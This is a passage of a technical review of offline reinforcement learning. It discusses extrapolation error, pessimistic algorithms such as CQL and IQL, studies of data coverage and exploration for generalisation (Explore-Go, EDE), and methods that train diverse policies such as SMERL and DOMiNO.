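Offline algorithms can also limit extrapolation error without extra data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises high values for actions that are rare or missing in the dataset. In the example above, the penalty lowers the value of "right" from 10. Once that value falls below 2, the update for a uses "left" and gives the correct value of 1.8, although the agent has learned nothing about going right. Such methods are called *pessimistic* because they treat unfamiliar actions as poor.

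Other algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to actions like those in the dataset. TD3+BC adds a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded action to TD3, an online algorithm for continuous actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) updates its value estimates without evaluating unrecorded actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats extrapolation error as a basic difficulty of offline learning and presents these algorithms among the main ways to control it.

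Pessimistic methods reduce the data coverage an agent needs. An agent without pessimism chooses the policy with the highest estimated return, so one poorly covered policy with an inflated estimate can mislead it. It therefore needs data that cover every policy it might choose. A pessimistic agent lowers its return estimates for poorly covered policies, so it can succeed if the data cover one good policy.

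However, a pessimistic learner can ignore rare but valuable data. Suppose "right" is worth 10 but appears once in the dataset, among thousands of examples of "left". A strong penalty could hold its value below 2, and the agent would never go right. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also note that value estimates are inevitably biased when limited coverage forces a policy to stay near the data.

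### Which algorithms need coverage?

The largest of the early comparisons is in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Schweighofer and colleagues used six simulated environments with deterministic outcomes: two classic control problems, two grid worlds and two simplified Atari games. In each, they collected data in five ways:

- a random policy
- an expert policy
- a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data
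- an expert policy that took a random action 20% of the time
- the full replay data of an online agent

They repeated each collection five times, which gave 150 datasets, and trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five random seeds, for 6,750 runs in all.

The algorithms differed in whether they needed high SACo (many distinct state-action pairs) or high TQ (high average returns):

| Algorithms | Treatment of unrecorded actions | Datasets on which they did well |
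|---|---|---|
| DQN and two variants | No restriction | High SACo |
| Two methods that estimate the behaviour policy's own values | No restriction when choosing the final action | Mostly high SACo, but results varied greatly by environment |
| BCQ, CQL and critic-regularised regression | Penalty or restriction | High SACo, high TQ, or moderate levels of both |
| Behaviour cloning | Copies recorded actions and learns no values | High TQ |

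This pattern is consistent with extrapolation error. DQN has no protection against overestimated values, so it depends on the data to correct them. Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, but it can only be as good as the behaviour it copies. Replay data, which combined fairly high SACo with fairly high TQ, suited most of the algorithms.

The experiment measured returns, not value errors, so the link to extrapolation is an inference. Schweighofer and colleagues also scored each run by its best policy from any point in training, which they identified by testing policies in the environment. A real offline learner could not run those tests, and this scoring would make an algorithm whose performance rises and then collapses look better than it should.

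Varied data can help even an agent that learns by copying and has no value function. *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (2025) examines how to compress a large dataset into a tiny one that can train a policy in about a second. When the policy fitted the compressed data poorly, original datasets with more varied states gave better results than those with more high-quality states.

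Santos and colleagues tested coverage more directly by increasing it in existing datasets. They trained DQN and CQL in six environments, on data from policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad. They then repeated the training with every state-action pair included at least once. Where states were continuous, they divided them into bins to count the pairs.

DQN did poorly on data from optimal or near-optimal policies, but improved substantially in every environment when the missing state-action pairs were added. Even an agent that only needs to follow the best route must estimate the value of leaving it, because the Bellman update compares the actions at each state on the route. CQL already did well on the narrow datasets and gained little from the extra pairs.

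The added coverage reversed the ranking of the two algorithms, putting DQN ahead of CQL, especially when the behaviour policy was far from optimal. Santos and colleagues attribute the reversal to CQL's pessimism about useful state-action pairs that were rare in the data. They used the same penalty weight throughout, so a weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Even when the datasets covered every state-action pair, both algorithms did worse as the data moved further from the distribution that an optimal policy would produce. A likely reason is that random batches seldom include a pair that appears only once in the dataset, so value information passes through it slowly. In the grid tasks, the agent would see such a pair about 200 times during training, compared with about 31,000 times for each of the 320 pairs in an evenly distributed dataset.

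Nor was full coverage necessary. In MountainCar, Santos and colleagues compared three datasets on which DQN did well:

| Behaviour policy | Share of pairs covered | Average value error | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all pairs | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| Optimal, with 30% random actions | 0.68 | 2.45 | 0.97 |
| Random, but favouring better actions | 0.61 | 3.49 | 0.91 |

Value error rose as coverage fell, but the highest reward came from a dataset that lacked about a third of the state-action pairs. An agent only needs its values to rank actions correctly in the states it visits, so errors in other states may do no harm.

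### Data collected without a task

If coverage protects a value function, it may make sense to collect varied data first and choose the task later. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* with a procedure called ExORL. An agent first explores without any reward. The researchers then choose a task, calculate the reward for every recorded transition and train an offline agent on the result. The same data can be used for several tasks, as long as someone can write a reward function for each.

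The study compared nine ways of collecting data. One was to act at random. Three rewarded the agent for reaching transitions that a predictive model got wrong, two rewarded wide coverage of states, and three trained the agent to perform distinct skills. Each dataset normally held one million transitions. Five algorithms then learned from the data: behaviour cloning, critic-regularised regression, CQL, TD3+BC and plain TD3, which has no protection against extrapolation error.

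TD3 usually did best. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the exploratory data left fewer unrecorded actions whose values TD3 could estimate wrongly and gave it more trajectories to stitch together, although they did not measure value errors. TD3+BC was at a disadvantage because it pulled its policy towards recorded actions that served no particular task.

The largest gain came on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Yarats and colleagues trained TD3 separately on exploratory data and on the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to stand. Average performance across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping) was 106% higher with the exploratory data. Three of those tasks were new to that agent, so the figure mainly reflects how well the data transferred to other tasks rather than how useful it was for standing.

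Two other environments showed the limits of exploration:

- With Jaco, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, random data beat the data from all eight purposeful exploration methods. Those methods drove the arm into positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random movements kept the hand near its starting position.
- With Cheetah, a simulated running robot, agents trained on exploratory data fell well short of the best policy. Yarats and colleagues think that the exploration methods visited too few of the high-reward states, which involve fast, coordinated running.

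In both cases the data were varied, but much of the variety was not where the task needed it. Mixing exploratory and task-specific data reduced this problem. Yarats and colleagues varied the proportions while holding the total at one million transitions. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained on task data alone. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning gained much less from the mixture, so the benefit of varied data again depended on the algorithm.

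### Larger datasets, larger models and longer tasks

The early experiments used small networks and at most ten million transitions. Later work has tested some of the same ideas with larger models, more tasks and far more data.

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) studies *in-context reinforcement learning*. In this approach, a model trains on records from many related tasks, then adapts to a new task by reading its own recent attempts, without changing its weights. The usual method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action in records of other agents learning. Tarasov and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict values instead, and compared the methods on more than 150 datasets.

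In grid worlds where the agent had to find hidden goals, every value-based method beat Algorithm Distillation on average. On goals absent from training, CQL beat it by 28.8%, IQL by 23.7% and DQN by 16.6%. The score was the agent's performance over 100 attempts, relative to an expert's.

The coverage experiments varied the number of training goals and the number of learning records for each goal. More of either generally helped every method. In the harder grids, where the agent had to find a key before a door, value-based methods did nearly as well with one record per goal as with five, once there were enough goals. Algorithm Distillation did much worse without the repeated records. In the smallest grid, it slightly outperformed CQL and IQL with one record for each of 20 or 40 goals. Adding goals or records also added data, so these experiments do not separate the effect of environment diversity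 from the effect of data quantity.

The older finding that unprotected algorithms need varied data also held in the grid worlds. DQN did best on data from early in training, when behaviour was unskilled and exploratory. On data from late in training, when behaviour was skilled and less varied, it did much worse than CQL and IQL. But in simulated robots with continuous actions, TD3 scored below even Algorithm Distillation, while TD3+BC and IQL beat it on most datasets.

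That result differs sharply from ExORL, where TD3 usually performed best in continuous control. The difference probably arises because Tarasov and colleagues used records of agents learning specific tasks, whereas ExORL's agents explored for variety. TD3's success in ExORL therefore seems to depend on unusually broad coverage, and dropping the protections on an ordinary dataset would be risky. Fellows and colleagues observe that standard offline benchmarks have limited behavioural diversity and coverage, which may favour algorithms designed to stay close to the data.

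A much larger experiment suggests that coverage alone does not keep value errors small on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on datasets of up to one billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. The four simulated tasks included moving up to eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The data came from scripts that moved objects, pressed buttons or walked through the maze at random. Park and colleagues checked that the data had good coverage by showing that the same algorithms could learn simpler versions of the tasks from data collected by the same scripts.

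None of the four standard algorithms tested solved all four full-sized tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the dataset grew. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the length of the tasks. They built a simpler test, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. The agent had to choose the correct one of two actions in each state, and a mistake sent it back to the start. DQN's value errors grew with distance from the goal. Missing actions could not explain these errors, because the datasets covered the possibilities evenly. Each update copied a slightly wrong estimate from the next state and added a small error of its own.

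A partial remedy is to update over several recorded steps at once. An *n-step return* adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimated value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With 64-step returns (n = 64), information from the end of a 4,096-state lock passes through about 64 estimates instead of 4,096. The 64-step version of DQN had much smaller value errors than the one-step version, although both had similar Bellman errors on individual updates. Multi-step returns also improved results on many of the full-sized tasks. A method that combined multi-step returns with intermediate goals was the only one to make real progress on all four, but it did not master them.

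Longer updates change what the data must contain, because all n recorded actions count towards the value of the first one. A single bad action among them can make a good first action look poor. Park and colleagues note that their method assumes near-optimal behaviour within short segments of the data. Random single actions are enough to correct the value of "right" in the earlier example, but they are less useful to a learner that uses longer updates than varied sequences of competent behaviour.

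An agent may also be able to detect when its value estimates are unreliable. Fellows and colleagues train several models of the environment on the same offline data, run the policy in each and take the median return as the estimate. Where the data are sparse, the models tend to disagree, which gives a warning before anyone deploys the policy. On datasets collected for broad coverage, these estimates had less than a quarter of the average error of a standard method based on a learned value function.

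## Does varied experience help an agent in situations it has not seen?

A deployed agent will meet situations it did not see in training. Varied experience can teach it what to do in states it could have visited during training but had no reason to. It can also help in states the agent could not have reached during training, though this benefit is less certain and depends partly on the accuracy of the agent's value estimates.

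### Reachable and unreachable tasks

The usual test is *zero-shot transfer* in a contextual decision process. The agent trains on a fixed set of tasks, then attempts other tasks from the same distribution with no further learning. The *context* is what distinguishes one task from another, and it stays the same throughout an episode. For the point robot, it might be the robot's starting position and the positions of the block and the goal. Researchers score the agent by its return on the new tasks, which does not show whether safe behaviour also transfers.

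Much of the research on this question comes from a group at Delft University of Technology. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a test task *reachable* if it begins in a reachable state and *unreachable* otherwise. If the robot starts from a new position but the block and goal are where they were in training, the task is usually reachable. If the block is somewhere new, the task is unreachable.

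A policy that is optimal in every reachable state must be optimal on every reachable test task:

1. The test task begins in a reachable state.
2. Any state that the agent can get to from a reachable state is also reachable, so the whole episode stays within the reachable states.
3. The policy is optimal in all of those states, so it earns the highest possible return.

Acting well in every reachable state needs no generalisation in the ordinary sense, since a lookup table with the right action for each state would be enough. An agent with a single task needs to act well only in the states that its best policy visits, but an agent that will face new tasks may also need to act well in other reachable states.

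*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows on a 5 × 5 grid that exploring more in training can help an agent that starts somewhere new. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agents stored their values in a table, so generalisation by a neural network played no part. The first agent took its best-known action most of the time and a random action otherwise. The second favoured actions it had tried less often, by adding a bonus of c√(log t / N) to each action's value, where N is the number of times it had taken that action in that state, t is the total number of steps and c sets the size of the bonus. Both quickly learned the best route in training. Over 100 runs, the second agent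 also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the first did worse and its results varied widely.

The argument gives no guarantee for unreachable tasks. A policy can be optimal in every reachable state and still choose any action elsewhere, because its training never constrained it there. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) note in *Explore-Go* that such a policy can perform arbitrarily badly on unreachable tasks. Even for reachable tasks, the argument assumes the policy is optimal in every reachable state, which a neural network in a large environment will seldom be.

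### The cross-shaped grid

Exploration often improves performance on unreachable tasks anyway, and Weltevrede and colleagues use a small example to explain why. An agent moves around a cross-shaped grid and receives a reward for reaching the centre. In each of the four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour. The agent can also step directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next. The test tasks have the same starting points but a white background, and they are unreachable because no action changes the background.

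Suppose the agent starts at the top when the background is blue. On the best path it always moves down against blue and never against any other colour. A policy that depended only on colour would therefore score perfectly in training but have no basis for choosing an action against white.

The correlation disappears if the agent also visits the other arms, where it meets blue states in which the best action is left, right or up, and red states in which the best action is down. In a cross with two cells in each arm, the four best paths contain 8 states before the goal, and colour predicts the best action in all of them. Across all 32 reachable states besides the goal, each colour occurs equally often with each action, so the mutual information between colour and best action falls from log 4, about 1.39, to 0.

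The extra states act like *data augmentation*, which means training a network on altered copies of its examples, such as recoloured or cropped pictures. The agent should move down from the top of the cross whatever the background colour, so training on several colours helps the network learn to ignore colour. The agent produces these variations by moving around, whereas in ordinary augmentation a developer has to decide which alterations are harmless.

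Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea with PPO, an algorithm that learns mainly from data its current policy has just collected. Ordinary PPO learned the training tasks almost perfectly but did not consistently solve the white tasks. A version that began each episode with up to eight random steps learned more slowly but reached similar training performance and did significantly better on the white tasks. The researchers deliberately built the colour correlation into the training tasks, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it matters in more realistic tasks.

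### The Four Rooms experiment

The group's 2023 experiment used a less contrived task called Four Rooms, a grid world of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Tasks differ in the agent's starting position and direction, and in where the goal and doorways are. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN from 40 starting states for 500,000 steps.

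The researchers steadily lowered the agent's probability of acting at random from 1 to 0.01, over periods ranging from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000, with three settings in between. Over the whole run, the agent with the shortest decay acted at random about 6% of the time, and the one with the longest about 50%. The replay buffer was large enough to keep every transition. All the agents collected the same amount of data, so the comparison separates the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

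The researchers used two test sets of 40 starting states. For the reachable set, they kept the doorways and goal of each training task but changed the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable set, they also changed the doorways to a layout absent from training. Over 100 seeds, longer exploration made little difference to training performance, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the policy was optimal and improved performance on both test sets.

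A further experiment changed how the agent sampled from its buffer. Ordinary sampling gives every stored transition the same chance of being drawn, so familiar routes dominate once exploration fades. The alternative gave every distinct state-action pair the same chance. SACo would not measure this difference in sampling. Both agents trained for a million steps, with exploration fading over the first 500,000. The ordinary agent's test performance then began to decline, while the agent with even sampling kept improving and finished ahead on every measure except training performance.

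Weltevrede and colleagues also tested where in the network the benefit arose. They froze the early layers, reset the later ones and retrained those on narrow data from near-optimal routes. The agents soon recovered their earlier performance in both training and tests, and those whose early layers had learned from more varied data still did better in the tests. This suggests that varied data had improved how the network represented states. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration has benefits beyond better representations. Their grid example supports this, but only for a reachable task, where the agent can learn the right actions directly.

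### The cost in value error

Varied transitions can also make the value function less accurate. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, trained DQN on 200 Four Rooms tasks and tested it on 200 unreachable ones. When they added a small share of random transitions to the replay buffer, training performance hardly changed and test performance improved slightly, but the average value error over all reachable states increased. The extra transitions introduce extrapolation error because many lead to unfamiliar states where the agent may never have tried the action it would choose next.

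Inaccurate values can both help and harm generalisation. In the cross-shaped grid, even a wrong action in some of the blue states would weaken the false link between blue and moving down. But to fit the wrong values, the network might have to rely on accidental combinations of colour and position, which would create new false correlations. In Four Rooms, the benefit of the random transitions slightly outweighed the harm.

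### Explore-Go

Explore-Go, the method behind the modified PPO in the cross-shaped grid, aims to increase coverage while keeping value error low. Each training episode has four steps:

1. Choose a random number k between 0 and a maximum K.
2. Follow an exploration policy for k steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode and let the main agent take over.
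4. Train the main agent only on the transitions it collects from that point on.

The main agent then tries to solve the task from an unfamiliar state. Its data include the consequences of the actions it prefers there, so the Bellman update depends less on guesses. The method changes only the distribution of starting states, so it also works with algorithms such as PPO that need data from their current policy.

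In the Four Rooms experiments with DQN, K was 50 and an episode could last 100 steps. The exploration policy received a bonus of 1/√N for a state-action pair that the agent had visited N times during training, but only the first time the pair occurred in an episode. PPO needed a separate exploration agent, which learned from the transitions that the main agent did not use. The comparisons included exploration steps in the total, so Explore-Go trained on less data than the ordinary algorithms for the same number of environment steps.

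The method has had mixed results across algorithms and benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base algorithm | Effect on test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped grid | PPO | Significant improvement |
| Four Rooms | DQN, PPO | Improvement with both, although PPO did worse in training |
| My Way Home, a first-person maze | APPO, a parallel form of PPO | Significant improvement |
| Two simulated robot tasks, from the robot's state | SAC, for continuous actions | Slight improvement of doubtful significance |
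| The same robot tasks, from images | RAD, which adds random image crops to SAC | Significant improvement on one task |
| Procgen, 16 video games | PPO | No clear difference on 11, apparently better on 3 and worse on 2 |

In the maze, the goal had 4 possible positions in training and 14 in the test. The agent could not move the goal, so it had to generalise to tasks it could not have reached during training.

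Procgen is a harder benchmark because a program generates a very wide range of levels for each game. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy performed poorly on Procgen. In the three games that seemed to benefit, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can reach a new state without travelling far. Most of the successful tests involved reaching a particular place or position, and it is unclear how well the method would work with other kinds of goal.

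When Weltevrede and colleagues put the exploration transitions back into DQN's replay buffer, value error rose and test performance fell, which more directly supports the idea that accurate values matter. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and value error.

### Continuous exploration

Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), a method that keeps exploring throughout training and favours actions whose values are uncertain. Some of this uncertainty is permanent, because the agent may be unable to tell which task it is in and the same action may have different values in different tasks. EDE therefore tries to measure only the uncertainty that more data could remove.

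EDE uses several value estimators, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. Suppose two estimators each predict two equally likely returns. If both predict 0 and 10, they agree that the return varies, and more data would add little. If one predicts 0 and 0 and the other predicts 10 and 10, they disagree, and more data could show which is right. The total variance is 25 in both cases, but EDE gives an exploration bonus only in the second.

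EDE also runs many copies of the agent in parallel with bonuses of different sizes. This component, *temporally equalised exploration* (TEE), keeps the data varied after the agent has learned the training tasks.

On Procgen's test levels, EDE's median score was almost three times the previous best for a value-based method, and its mean score was close to the best policy-based method's. Both the uncertainty estimate and TEE contributed to EDE's performance. Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than ordinary DQN. EDE also scored 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game, compared with 4.3% for the same base agent with its usual exploration. Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has no separate test set, so it measures how well an agent learns across many environments.

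Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with TEE in Four Rooms, using visit counts to guide exploration in both. TEE explored a larger share of the state-action pairs but had a higher value error and did worse on unreachable tasks. Increasing ordinary DQN's exploration bonus fifty-fold also made the replay buffer more varied, but it did not make the value function more accurate. Explore-Go generalised better than both with less exploration. The comparison does not show which complete method is better, because it left out EDE's uncertainty estimates and EDE has the stronger results on Procgen.

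### How temporal-difference learning can weaken generalisation

The way an agent learns values may limit how well its experience carries over to new states. The Bellman update is a form of *temporal-difference learning*, in which the agent adjusts one estimate towards another. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) compares it with Monte Carlo learning, in which the agent adjusts its estimate towards the return it received.

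Their analysis begins with values stored in a table. They split the value function into components, each of which has a number λ between −1 and 1 (an eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix). A component with λ = 1 is the same in every state. One with λ = −1 switches sign at each step. If a component starts with error e₀, its error after training for time t is

$$e_{\text{TD}}(t) = e_0\,\exp\big(-(1-\gamma\lambda)\,t\big), \qquad e_{\text{MC}}(t) = e_0\,\exp(-t)$$

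for temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning respectively. With γ = 0.99, temporal-difference learning reduces the error in the switching component at a rate of 1.99 and the error in the constant component at a rate of 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. Monte Carlo learning reduces both at a rate of 1. Temporal-difference learning therefore picks up abrupt differences between successive states early and the overall level of the values late.

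A neural network can generalise between states because an update for one state also changes its predictions for others. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting abrupt differences early in training pushes the network towards treating states separately, much like a lookup table. Their experiments support this. On tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by temporal differences generalised less between states than networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, and even less than untrained networks.

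One remedy is *distillation*, in which a new network learns to copy the finished policy and so avoids temporal-difference learning. Distillation improved performance on new Procgen levels and made policies less sensitive to small changes in their input. Varied experience may therefore be of limited use if the learning method discourages the network from sharing information between states. Temporal-difference learning does not rule out generalisation, however, since EDE uses it and did well on new Procgen levels.

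### More data or more environments?

Offline agents cannot explore, so their developers must choose between recording more behaviour in the same environments and recording it in new ones. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) examined this choice using Procgen games and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find products that match written requests. In most of the Procgen experiments, the agents trained on data from 200 levels of each game and then played 100 new levels.

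Increasing the number of training levels, to as many as 100,000, improved performance on new levels for every offline algorithm, but increasing the size of the dataset did not. This fits the idea of reachability, because a new level can add states that further play on the old levels could never produce. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes, however, that reinforcement learning benchmarks typically have orders of magnitude fewer training environments than standard supervised learning benchmarks have training examples.

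Mediratta and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did better than BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer-based methods on both training and new levels, even when half the data came from a policy half as good as the expert. When they trained and tested on a single level with such mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat behaviour cloning on most games, so the weakness of these methods appeared when they had to learn from many environments at once. With the mixed data, the gap between training and test performance was similar for all methods, which suggests that the value-based ones struggled to learn the training levels themselves. Every offline method did worse than online PPO on new levels.

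The ranking was different in Tarasov and colleagues' in-context experiments, where value-based methods performed better. Unlike the agents on Procgen, however, those agents could use their own recent attempts at a new task.

Unfamiliar states can be a problem even in the environment where the training data was collected. Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that offline agents often performed poorly because they entered states outside their training data, rather than because they chose badly in familiar ones. Data that covered a wide range of states helped, even when the recorded behaviour was not very good.

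### Uneven coverage across environments

How data are distributed across environments also matters. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) point out in *Generalization in offline RL* that if two tasks are equivalent but the data cover one much better than the other, a pessimistic agent may learn a difference between them that does not exist.

Researchers studied this with a simulated two-joint arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits on the circle, at one of four points 90 degrees apart in training and at any point in the test. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best. To isolate the effect of pessimism, the researchers trained a network on artificially lowered values. The reductions were the same at all four shoulder positions in one version and differed between positions in the other. The table gives test returns averaged over 50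 seeds, and the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest reduction in value | Same at all four positions | Different between positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Heavy pessimism did no harm when it was consistent, but much milder, inconsistent pessimism did. Training returns stayed close to 1 in every case except the last, where inconsistent pessimism gave a return of only 0.51 even on the training tasks. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that, for very wide networks, consistent pessimism of any size can allow optimal generalisation if the best action stays far enough ahead of the others.

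Data augmentation can help a policy act consistently across situations that call for the same action. In a second experiment, IQL learned from data recorded at only one shoulder position. When the data mixed good and poor behaviour, its average test return was 0.34. Training on copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised this to 0.68. Penalising the policy network for giving different outputs for the original and rotated versions raised it to 0.96. The approach relied on knowing in advance that rotation should not affect the best action, and the researchers tested it only on this small task.

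## How much task performance does diversity cost?

An agent that practises several ways of doing a task will usually earn less reward from some of them than from the best way it knows. How much reward it loses depends on how many good solutions the task has and on how the training objective balances reward against diversity. The agent may recover the loss later if its varied experience leads to a better policy or prepares it for a change in its environment.

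### A weighted sum or a constraint

A *weighted sum* adds a diversity term to the return:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\; \sum_i R(\pi_i) + c\,D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

R is a policy's expected return, D measures the diversity in behaviours across the set of policies, and c is the amount of return the agent will give up for one unit of diversity. The main alternative is a *constraint*, which maximises diversity among policies that reach a set fraction α of the best return, R*:

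$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\; D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_i) \ge \alpha R^* \text{ for every } i$$

This has the same form as a constrained decision process for safety, with a minimum return in place of a maximum cost.

Suppose an agent has a policy with the best possible return, 100, and is choosing a second one from three candidates:

| Candidate | Return | Added diversity | Weighted score, c = 0.5 | Weighted score, c = 1 | Allowed if α = 0.9? |
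|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the best policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Moderately different | 92 | 10 | 97 | 102 | Yes |
| Very different | 80 | 30 | 95 | 110 | No |

The constraint sets a minimum score of 90, which rules out the policy that scores 80 however diverse it is, so the agent picks the one that scores 92. An agent that maximises the weighted sum never picks that policy. It picks the copy when the weight c is below two thirds and the policy that scores 80 when c is above.

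Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, saw similar jumps when they trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand. As they changed the weight, the agent switched abruptly between standing poorly with high diversity and standing well with little diversity. Changing α in the constrained version moved the agent smoothly between the two.

Requiring policies to reach a fraction of the best return makes sense only when returns are positive, a condition that *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) states. If the point robot's best return were −39, 90% of it would be −35.1, which no policy could reach. A fixed margin below the best return avoids this problem. With a margin of 5, the robot could use any route that scored at least −44.

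### SMERL

Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL) uses such a margin. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (*One Solution is Not All You Need*, 2020) designed SMERL to prepare an agent for changed surroundings by training it in only one environment.

They first train an ordinary agent to estimate the best return. SMERL then trains one policy with several skills and selects a skill at random for each episode. The agent always receives the task reward. It also receives the usual skill-discovery bonus, for states that let a classifier identify the skill, but only if the episode's return is within the margin ε of the best:

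$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + c\,\mathbf{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill z, and p is the probability of choosing that skill. A skill that does the task badly gets no reward for being unusual.

When the environment changes, the agent tries each skill once and keeps the one with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues' theory covers changes where the new best policy had a return within ε of the best in the original environment and follows the same path in both environments. An obstacle blocking the shortest route is one such change if a slightly longer route is still open.

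Kumar and colleagues used SMERL to train five skills on each of three simulated robots, then added obstacles, pushed a joint or disabled motors. SMERL was at least as robust as standard agents trained without a diversity bonus, whether they had one policy or five. It usually matched or beat an agent trained on the plain sum of task reward and diversity bonus, although that agent did better when a walking robot's motors failed. The experiments used only three random seeds, and every method failed on most tasks when the changes were large.

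The returns of the five skills on one task, in which a running robot had to reach a goal, show why it helped to have a choice:

| Force on a joint | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | **−72.3** |
| 300 | **−222.7** | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | **−283.7** | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | **−1,238.3** | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

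Skill 3 was the worst without a force and the best at a force of 500. Without a force, the average return across skills was about −91, so choosing a skill at random would have scored about 19 points lower than always using skill 5. The agent avoids most of that loss by testing the skills, but it has to run the bad ones too. At a force of 300, finding skill 1 meant also running skill 4, which scored −1,238.7. On a physical robot, a trial that bad could do damage.

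### DOMiNO

Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality (DOMiNO) adjusts the balance between reward and diversity during training. Zahavy and colleagues describe each policy by its average *features*, such as the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. Each policy earns a diversity reward for moving its average away from the nearest other policy's average in the set. One policy learns from the task reward alone, and its return is the estimate of R*.

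The other policies maximise the diversity reward plus μ times the task reward. The user chooses α, which sets the minimum return at αR*. The algorithm raises μ when a policy's return falls below this minimum and lowers μ when the return is above it.

With α at 0.9, ten policies for the standing task learned behaviours that included standing on either leg, spreading the legs and stamping. A lower α allowed more diverse behaviours. An optional version of the reward also limits diversity by falling to zero once the policies are a chosen distance apart. SMERL's bonus rule could produce equally good sets, but it needed careful tuning, and the best bonus weight for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

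Zahavy and colleagues then changed the robot or its surroundings, ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes and kept the best. The best policy performed about as well as a standard single-policy agent under small changes, and scored 1.5 to 2 times as much under larger ones. The standard agent was itself failing under the larger changes, so these ratios do not mean that the robot still performed well. Choosing the policy also took 100 episodes in the changed environment, compared with five for SMERL.

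### Diverse Exploration

SMERL and DOMiNO prepare a set of policies for later use, but a set of policies can also help an agent improve at its original task. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) deploy several policies at once to collect data, after checking that each is "safe", meaning that its expected return is, with high probability, no worse than that of a baseline such as the current policy. This definition does not require a policy to avoid dangerous states, so the point robot could clip a corner of the block to save time and still count as safe.

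Each round has five steps:

1. Run the approved policies, dividing the episodes equally among them.
2. Set aside a fifth of the new data for training and the rest for testing.
3. Train one candidate policy on all the training data and the others on random resamples of it, so that the candidates differ.
4. Estimate each candidate's return from the test data, and approve those that pass a statistical test against the current policies at the 95% level.
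5. Deploy the approved candidates, or keep the current policies if none passes.

The fourth step uses importance sampling, which gives precise estimates for candidates that resemble the policy that collected the data and noisy estimates for others. If only one policy collects data, a better candidate that differs from that policy may therefore fail the test because its estimate is too uncertain, and close copies of the current policy are easier to approve.

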